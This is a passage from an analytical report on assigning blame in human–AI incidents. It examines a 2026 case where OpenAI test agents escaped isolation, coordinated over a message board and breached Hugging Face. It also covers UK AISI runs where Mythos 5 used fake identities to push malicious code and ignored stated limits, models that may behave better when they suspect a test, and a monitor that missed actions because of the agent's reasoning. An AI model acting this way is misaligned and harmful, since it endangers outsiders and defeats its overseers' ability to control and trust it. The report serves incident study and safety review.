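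The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed their actual shares, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six group averages, and they rated another person in the same position in much the same way. In the bank experiments, by contrast, people took on responsibility for no clear reason. But the students had made a hundred decisions with each classifier and learned after each one whether they were right. Nobody had been harmed, and most of the questions were about how much the students had relied on the classifier. People may be able to judge contribution quite well when they have feedback and nobody asks them who is to blame.

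### Do people follow the formula?

In *Spreading the Blame* (2010), Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested whether people's judgments follow the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility. Each participant played a game with three computer players in which all four counted the triangles in a complicated diagram. After each round, the participant assigned responsibility for the team's result to each player. Different groups of participants played under different rules for combining the four answers into a team result.

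Under the Chockler–Halpern measure, the scores depend on the rule, as they did for the engineers' approvals. Suppose all four players get the count wrong. Each mistake scores 1 if one right answer would have been enough to win, and 1/4 if the team needed all four. People's judgments also changed with the rule, and the Chockler–Halpern measure predicted them better than the other models Gerstenberg and Lagnado tried. In later work with Ro'i Zultan, they found that people also consider how important a player's contribution seemed before the game began, which the basic measure leaves out.

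In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, people's judgments differed from the measure. If the main driver fails to swerve and the backup fails to step in, either could have saved the pedestrian, so both score 1. The measure doesn't distinguish between humans and machines, but people did. People seem to follow the structure of an event fairly well when judging a counting game, but to bring in other considerations when someone has died and one of the parties is a machine.

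### What reviewers can take from this

Reviewers' most likely error is to blame the human too much relative to the machine when both failed and the human was supposed to be supervising. The evidence for this bias is weaker in other arrangements, and there is little sign of it when only the machine made a mistake. A reviewer who has read about moral crumple zones could also overcorrect by excusing an operator like the one in Tempe, who was streaming a television programme during the trip.

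Reviewers can run a version of these experiments on themselves. Before deciding how much to blame the engineer for the lost customer records, they could imagine that a human contractor had written the same change with the same misleading label. If the engineer then seems less to blame, they should look for a fact about the agent that justifies the difference. For example, the company may have told its engineers that the agent often mislabels deletions, which would be a good reason to expect more care. If they find no such fact, the harsher judgment is probably bias.

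It would also help to judge each party separately before assigning percentages of blame, and to give reviewers the agent's error rates. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logs that record both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. In its example of a moral crumple zone, an operator is blamed for approving a casualty's triage category (the priority given to them) with no means of checking it. Without such a log, reviewers may assume that the engineer saw the danger as clearly as they do.

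It is unclear how far these findings apply to trained investigators, because almost all the participants were members of the public or students who read a short story and answered a few questions. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) wanted to know how an outsider such as an auditor assigns responsibility, but their participants were university students. An investigator has weeks to work and can interview witnesses and ask for the logs. The bank stories left out who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on assumptions about humans and AI, whereas an investigator can often find out who made it.

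Training may not remove the bias, though. In the hospital experiment by Lea and colleagues, patient safety experts also chose punitive measures more often when the patient had died. Investigators' extra time helps only if they use it to examine the parts of the case that the public would overlook, and a company under pressure may prefer that they use it to investigate the employee. The studies are a better guide to juries, whose members are ordinary people, but real jurors hear both sides and deliberate together. The Florida jury gave the Tesla driver 67 per cent of the fault, close to the 65 per cent that participants gave the bank employee, but the driver had taken his eyes off the road, while the employee had made no identifiable mistake.

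## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, and the decisions of the people in charge

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody was approving the agents' steps one by one, so the case had no equivalent of the driver in Tempe. Headlines called the agents "rogue", but OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, and several of their decisions affected whether the breach could happen.

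### What people knew, and when

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it gives its customers, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI relied on isolation to contain the agents, but they got past it. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

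| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission | Training runs continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | Staff take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it with new restrictions |
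| 7 July | The rebuilt service is working | Cyber evaluations restart |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI notices the breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face finds it and announces it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs and investigate |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to check whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff found evidence of their own agents' involvement only on 20 July, the day after an alert triggered by a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

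The shutdown then took more than a week. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

The responders on 27 June had seen that agents were using the internal service as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. They therefore repaired a software flaw without knowing that agents meant to work separately had been working together. OpenAI writes that evaluations "resumed" on 7 July but does not identify who approved the restart.

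### Misaligned models or ordinary management failures?

OpenAI first treated the breach as a security problem. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A misaligned model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer did not intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had trained the main research model to be highly persistent, and that model's agents rarely gave up. The technical report calls the combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents "rare and unexpected".

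OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day, and they describe its staff's part differently. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should" have, which admits not just that an earlier response was possible but that people fell short of a standard. It adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated warning signs contributed to the incident.

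An outside team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, also investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' conduct but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs, so it can't establish how much management contributed.

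A third account focuses mainly on management. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that talk of rogue agents helps a company build its defence. They describe the incident as a series of conventional safeguard failures over 64 days, from the first sighting to the final shutdown. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, also rejects the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, he told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the agent cheated to do what it was asked to do.

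Nguyen and colleagues are right about the stop rule. An investigator who stops at "the model was misaligned" has found a familiar, plausible explanation and a problem OpenAI knows how to work on, but has not yet examined anyone's decisions. The temptation to stop there is probably greater here than in the PocketOS case, where each company could blame another. The public AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as both the developer and a deployer. Other companies had supplied flawed software, but the model was the most convenient thing for OpenAI to blame.

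Nguyen and colleagues' case against OpenAI's staff is weaker in its details. Their entry for 27 June includes METR's count of about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages, but that count covers 8 to 13 July. The error makes the on-call staff seem to have dismissed something much larger than they saw. Nguyen and colleagues also find no evidence that OpenAI could not control the agents, which is fair if control means switching them off. But the agents regained internet access within two days of the rebuild, so the controls OpenAI was actually using had failed twice.

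The best reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that ignoring why the models acted would leave a cause unrepaired. If OpenAI had improved only its procedures for handling alerts, staff would stop the next run sooner, but a model that looks for a way out whenever a task seems impossible would still do so, including in places with no alarm. The problem also wasn't limited to one model. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, took part in the breach, though without the model's usual safeguards. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services.

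However, people's decisions also help explain why the models acted as they did. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such probing increased during one of the main model's training runs. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it gives ChatGPT users, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. People had chosen the rewards and left those protections out of the original tests, even if they had a good reason to leave them out.

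The main research model had also been in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, so a firm response in May might have changed what the model learned. If so, the missed warning was one cause of the misalignment, and the two explanations describe different parts of the same causal chain. OpenAI needs to fix both its training and its procedures.

### Seven hundred agents or one model?

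Reviewers who want to measure causal contribution have to decide how many agents to count. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

In a simple model, the breach required only the restart on 7 July and at least one agent willing to attack. If any of r agents could have caused the harm alone, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/r, as the engineers did when one approval was enough. With 700 agents, each agent's degree of responsibility is about 0.0014. The restart's is 1, because without it these agents would not have been running.

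Probably not every agent could have carried out the breach alone, since they shared discoveries and divided up the work. If the breach needed at least m of the r agents, each one's score rises to 1/(r − m + 1). The increase is small unless nearly all of them were needed. For example, if the breach needed 100 of the 700 agents, each would score 1/601.

The result changes if the reviewer counts copies of a model as one thing. Copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds. If the reviewer uses one variable for the research model's tendency to attack, and the breach would not have happened without that tendency, it scores 1, the same as the restart. If the research model's agents and GPT-5.6 Sol's agents could each have carried out the breach without the other's, each model scores 1/2. But OpenAI says the research model drove the main intrusion,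 and Sol's agents partly reused what others had found, so the research model's score is probably closer to 1.

The Shapley shares also depend on the number of agents counted, r. The restart adds the whole harm unless it comes before every agent in the order of joining, which happens in one of every r + 1 orders, so its share is r/(r + 1).

| How the reviewer counts | Score of each agent or model | Score of the restart | Restart's Shapley share |
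|---|---|---|---|
| 700 agents, any one sufficient | 1/700 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Two models, either one sufficient | 1/2 | 1 | 67% |
| One model | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The facts of the breach are the same in all three rows.

The best argument for counting agents separately is that they did not all behave alike. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack. Some may have run out of time or been busy with other projects, but OpenAI quotes several that called the attack unethical and stayed out of it. Copies of one model can act differently because they have different tasks, have read different messages or have worked for different lengths of time, so a reviewer who wants to know why some joined has to compare individual runs.

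It makes more sense to count the copies as one model when assessing their training. Voters in an election can change their minds separately, so each should have a separate variable. But retraining one copy while leaving the other 699 as they were would make it a different model. A fault in the training is also equally serious whether a customer runs one copy or a thousand.

At OpenAI, how the agents are counted mainly shifts responsibility between teams, because the same company trained the model and restarted the tests. It would matter more if the developer and the deployer were different companies. Suppose a customer restarts a badly trained agent after a warning, and the agent causes harm. With one copy running, the developer's model gets half of the Shapley value. With 700 copies, any of which could have caused the harm, the copies together get about 0.1 per cent. The developer's share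 of the responsibility for the same defect would fall to almost nothing because the customer had launched more copies.

A reviewer dividing responsibility between companies should therefore count the model once, and treat the number of copies as a decision by whoever launched them. That decision can contribute a lot to the harm. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outside company, launching 20,000 runs gives an 86 per cent chance of at least one attack. The real runs were not independent, because agents recruited each other through the board. This is another reason not to treat them as 700 separate culprits.

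The restart's score of 1 also depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. If staff had waited a week and then restarted with the same protections, they might only have postponed the breach. A restart with better monitoring is a more useful comparison. OpenAI says that the system it now uses, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the team would still have had to act on the alert to prevent the breach, and the alert of 27 June had not stopped the run.

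### The on-call advice of 27 June

Knowing that agents broke into another company two weeks later makes it easy to condemn the on-call staff. In the substitution test, reviewers consider what comparable responders would have done with the same information. The alert concerned suspicious network activity, and the responders traced it to a test of hacking ability. Such a test is supposed to look like hacking, so many competent people might have considered the alert explained.

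The responders had also seen the agents using a shared internal service to communicate and to reach other systems, which was not supposed to happen in the test. Agents had obtained administrator credentials the day before, though the responders apparently did not discover this until 5 July. A reviewer would need to know how much investigation was normal for such an alert, and whether anyone had told the on-call staff that agents in separate runs should not be able to communicate.

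In just culture terms, the advice looks most like at-risk behaviour, since the staff knew about the activity and seem to have thought the risk acceptable. The usual response is coaching. If they had no clear rule about when to stop a run, the system induced much of the error. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run, and severity levels that trigger escalation, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough.

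Somebody else may have had the authority to overrule the staff's advice, and reviewers should apply the same test to that person and to whoever approved the restart. By 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service, which is a much stronger warning than an alert about network activity. Staff had, however, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's maker. A competent security team might have thought that was enough if it saw the incident as a software flaw. A team that also knew about the May sighting and the message board would have had reason to ask what the agents would try next. If someone was responsible for passing that information on, that person may therefore deserve more blame than the people who approved the restart.

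Reviewers could test this fairly easily. They could take the records available on 27 June, mix them with records of harmless alerts, and ask security staff at other companies who don't recognise the incident which runs they would stop. If most of them let this run continue, OpenAI should change the rule before it criticises the people.

OpenAI's new rule reverses the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. Responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule still might not have stopped the run on 27 June. That alert was genuine, but the staff had an explanation for it, and tired people can easily mistake an explained alert for a false one. Training for the new rule should cover that mistake.

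### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for putting safety first.

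NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the employees' individual accounts. Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni, who also helped investigate the breach, says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

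OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company answered the researchers' public letter with an internal memo and a statement. In the memo, a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

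A just culture would not protect the researchers merely because they worked on safety. A company that investigates hacking has secrets it must keep, and under Reason's decision tree, knowingly breaking a workable rule is potentially reckless. Repeated breaches after a warning would make OpenAI's case stronger. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the evidence.

The rule also has to be clear enough to follow. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, so he could not have worked out from a general duty of confidentiality which technical details he could share. A reviewer would need to see the written limits and check whether he exceeded them. In Wang's case, the company is responsible for not removing her old access, but using it without a work reason would be her own choice. In her account, as NPR reports it, she explains why she had access but doesn't say whether she used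 it. The public evidence is not enough to decide any of the three cases.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "telling" that OpenAI dismissed three people who had raised alarms. They are assuming that the alarms were the reason for the dismissals, which is disputed. But privacy gives OpenAI no reason to keep the details from the researchers themselves, and if Korbak's account is accurate, he had no specific accusation to answer. An employer that wants its staff to trust how it distinguishes honest mistakes from misconduct should at least tell the accused how it classified their actions, and why.

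Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking up. The researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. As with the nurses after the Vaught trial, the fear is reasonable but the evidence is indirect. An employee who knows something about the restart of 7 July can see that two people who helped investigate the breach no longer work there. If the researchers consented, OpenAI could reduce this effect by letting an independent person examine the files and publish a short finding.

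### Who should set the terms of an inquiry?

According to Nguyen and colleagues, most of what the public knows about the breach comes from four sources. Two are from OpenAI, its technical report and a conference presentation. The third is a METR report that OpenAI could redact. Only the fourth, an account by Hugging Face, came from a party that did not need OpenAI's permission to publish.

Three days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, other AI executives were demanding more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that a spokesperson promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike, which was retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, according to the company's technical report. Such advisers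 can check the facts competently, but they work for the company under review.

METR and Redwood were more independent. Their three investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, so they spent six days on its premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

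But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the May sighting, the alert of 19 July and the slow shutdown. The alert of 27 June and the restart fell within the period, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later, and their questions were about agents. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

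METR says it knew its work might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but even an honest investigator has a reason to soften criticism if they rely on companies to invite them to investigate future incidents.

One advantage of the voluntary arrangement was speed. The investigators arrived eight days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement and published four weeks later, while the NTSB took about twenty months to adopt its report on the Tempe crash. A company may also show more to people it trusts. But *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni are themselves critical of how such audits are going, so the arrangement cannot rest on trust alone.

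A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident, and they can demand evidence that OpenAI would not volunteer. Most of them are interested in whether someone broke the law, so the on-call staff would have good reason to consult a lawyer before explaining their advice to an attorney general. American AI companies have no equivalent of aviation's separate safety inquiries. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents.

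IAPS also mentions media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such an incident. If that is true, the warning matters a great deal for blame, because it changes what managers should have expected. A review limited to the agents' behaviour in July would not cover such a warning.

Hugging Face, as the injured company, should also have some influence over the questions, because it could propose ones that OpenAI would rather leave out. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, its CEO, Clement Delangue, asks OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. But Hugging Face should not control the inquiry, since it has an interest in the answer and flaws of its own to explain.

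A body that is not under review and does not need the company's goodwill should choose the review's dates and questions. The company could ask it to withhold details that would help attackers or expose trade secrets, but the body would make the final decision and state publicly what kind of information it had removed. Courts and regulators would pursue blame separately, as in aviation. For this incident, the inquiry would start with the sighting in May and establish who approved the restart on 7 July and what they knew about the message board.

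## The UK AI Security Institute's test, and replaying an agent

Investigators can re-run an AI agent after an incident, as they did when agents targeted outsiders in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Nobody can similarly test whether a better-informed manager would have refused OpenAI's restart of 7 July.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks and find a hidden piece of data. Its *Incident Report* counts 122 runs. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

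In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project whose developers were not involved in the test. It expected a machine on the test network to download the code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It submitted the code as a proposed change and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer opened the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then used a second fake account to vouch for the change. A maintainer rejected the change, and the agent was still trying to get it accepted when it used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

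AISI lists several things it contributed itself:

- It gave the agents open internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools.
- It switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity.
- In some runs its instructions wrongly put the intended route off limits, so the task seemed to have no permitted solution.
- It did not tell the agents to leave outside systems and people alone.
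- It had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened. A general security alert exposed the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

Open internet access was a but-for cause of all of it, since no agent could have reached an outsider without a connection. AISI says evaluators commonly allowed such access, so the decision to allow it might pass a substitution test. But AISI also admits that it accepted the risk for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. In a later post, AISI (2026) takes the stricter view that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

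However, the set-up does not fully explain this behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when their instructions were correct, and the models differed under broadly the same conditions. Mythos 5 targeted outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, though some of them may not have been capable of it.

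### How the replay worked

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual replay, re-running the agent with one condition changed, to study the worst run. They work at AISI, so the institute was investigating an incident in its own test, but they focused on the model.

1. They picked the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
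2. They took a summary of the agent's work up to that point. Long runs use such summaries routinely, because a model can take in only so much text at once, and the summary then serves as the agent's memory.
3. They edited the summary. They first replaced words such as "persona", which made real people sound like characters in the exercise. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live public internet and that its attack would affect real people.
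4. They let the agent carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up realistic replies to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, even if the agent never carried it out.

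After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked, even with all 16 clarifications in place, when it did so in all 25 samples. After the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the agent attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

| What the summary contained | Samples with an attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
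| 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 100% |
| 16 clarifications and the prohibition | 3 of 25 | 12% |

The clarifications therefore made no visible difference to what the agent did, while the prohibition cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent. The sample was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 88-point drop runs from about 66 to 96 points. The clarifications may also have had an effect too small for the study to detect, since an agent with a true attack rate of 90 per cent would still attack in all 25 samples about 7 per cent of the time.

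### Would a prohibition have prevented the attack?

The order in the replay named the particular developers under attack. AISI could not have written it beforehand, because it did not know the agent would find them. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 0.88 in the blameworthiness formula to blame AISI for not giving that order.

Besides the prohibition, the added section included a reminder that the developers were real and outside the exercise, and an instruction to undo what the agent had already done to them. One of the 16 clarifications had already excluded the developers from the authorised targets, so the direct order probably mattered most, but the study did not test it alone.

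AISI could have given the agent a general rule at the start, such as an order to touch nothing outside the test network. The best evidence on such rules comes from Anthropic, which replayed a different incident involving Mythos 5. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the agent in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the agent's next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The worst run at AISI lasted far longer than three turns, so a rule in the opening instructions might have lost its effect long before the agent found the developers.

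Mythos 5 also broke some limits that AISI did set. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the agent tried a route that it had been told not to use. Those attempts harmed nobody because that route was the intended one, but they give reason to doubt that agents will follow written rules.

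The finding that facts made no difference may apply only late in an attack. By the replay's starting point, the agent had already posted a malicious bug report aimed at the developers. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's own replays of the same run. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays. That fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the agent stopped by itself in 2 per cent of replays, and in only 5 per cent when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum". One study edited a summary and the other edited the model's reasoning, but together they suggest that a warning works much better before the first harmful step than after it.

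For a reviewer, this makes AISI's lack of live monitoring look worse than its lack of a written rule. Someone watching the run could have stopped it or given a specific order at the moment when such orders work.

### When the model suspects a test

A replay takes place in a simulation, and a model that notices this may behave differently than it would in reality. It may attack more readily if it thinks its victims are fake, or behave better if it suspects that someone is testing its conduct.

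Järviniemi and colleagues checked for both. In only 9 per cent of their replays, Mythos 5 considered whether the replies to its commands were simulated, so such suspicion probably did not distort the model's results much. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

The institute also put eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises to see how often each would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or fewer. As a substitution test, this counts against Mythos 5, because most comparable models rarely did this. It doesn't clear all the others, though. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason they wrote down was that the attack would be hard to carry out.

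Anthropic's newer models did much better, with attack rates of 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But they also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test. A low attack rate in a replay is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Before blaming the conditions for an accident because an agent behaved perfectly in a replay, investigators should check whether the agent noticed the replay.

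### Four incidents that began with a false statement

AISI never told its agents that the internet was fake. In four incidents that Anthropic found in its own testing, Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
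| Mythos 5 | The whole internet was a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Its target was a real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted an account |
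| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Took over an outsider's machine and read personal information |

On 30 July Anthropic called the first three of these closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

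A false belief can shift fault to whoever caused it. If someone hands an actor a loaded gun and says it is a prop, that person is mostly to blame for the shot, unless the actor had reason to doubt them, such as having seen the gun being loaded. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether the agent's belief was reasonable and whether the agent would have acted differently without it, and replaying the agent can help with both.

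To test whether Mythos 5's belief was reasonable, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the replies it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1 per cent of the time during the incident. This suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but explained it away. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies saw each reply without the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet. Some of the gap must be the fault of whoever misconfigured the exercise. A better test would give the copies that statement too.

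To test whether the belief affected the model's actions, Anthropic changed the evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package. When given strong hints that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

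The false statement partly excuses Mythos 5, because it mostly stopped once it was certain of the truth. But it continued when it only had good reason to doubt the statement, and a careful person would have stopped at that point.

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack it. More evidence that the company was real changed almost nothing, but a banner forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's site from about 69 to 23 per cent. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Nobody had told the model that it had permission, and it almost never questioned its assumption. However, the instructions hadn't set any limits either, and one sentence setting them would probably have been enough to keep the model off the site.

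The early Opus 4.6 has the best excuse of the four. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic did not replay this run, but it tested a similar situation with the internal research model, whose target had shut down partway through. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, that model took it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. Without a way to quit, a model that would have stopped can evidently go on to attack strangers' machines. Still, the early Opus 4.6 carried on after writing that the machines might have nothing to do with the exercise.

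AISI contributed less to its agent's false belief than Anthropic and its partner did to theirs. A hacking exercise can encourage an agent to treat what it finds as part of the game, but Mythos 5 came up with most of the reasons for its belief itself. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90 per cent of its answers cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, although many human developers use Claude. Some cited the date being in 2026, which was the correct year. The investigators identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Because the errors all supported the same conclusion, they look more like a fault in the model, and so in its training, than like honest confusion. AISI's responsibility is for letting an agent with that fault reach real people.

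### Finding the culprit from the logs

Replay is slow, and it requires access to the model and a good record. Many reviewers will have only the logs. When a team has several agents, reviewers must first work out which one went wrong.

Researchers call this automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive mistake, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method tested identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the right step only 14.2 per cent. The models tested date from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

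A decisive mistake is defined counterfactually, so anyone who looks for one in a log is guessing how a replay would turn out. *AgenTracer*, a successor from later in 2025, used replays and deliberately planted faults to label failed runs, then trained a small model on the labels. That model beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When.

Logs include the agent's own account of what it was doing, a weakness that better models won't remove. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the record of the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. An agent's reasoning could mislead a human reviewer in the same way, so it may help to read what the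 agent did before reading its explanation.

But investigators can find incidents only by searching logs. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing as bad. Nobody could replay that many runs, so replay is for the few incidents that a search finds. It is easiest with a single agent. To replay the Hugging Face incident, investigators would have had to simulate hundreds of agents responding to each other.

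### Can an AI agent deserve blame?

Replay can show what an agent would have done under other conditions, but it can't settle the long-standing philosophical dispute over whether an agent can deserve blame for what it did.

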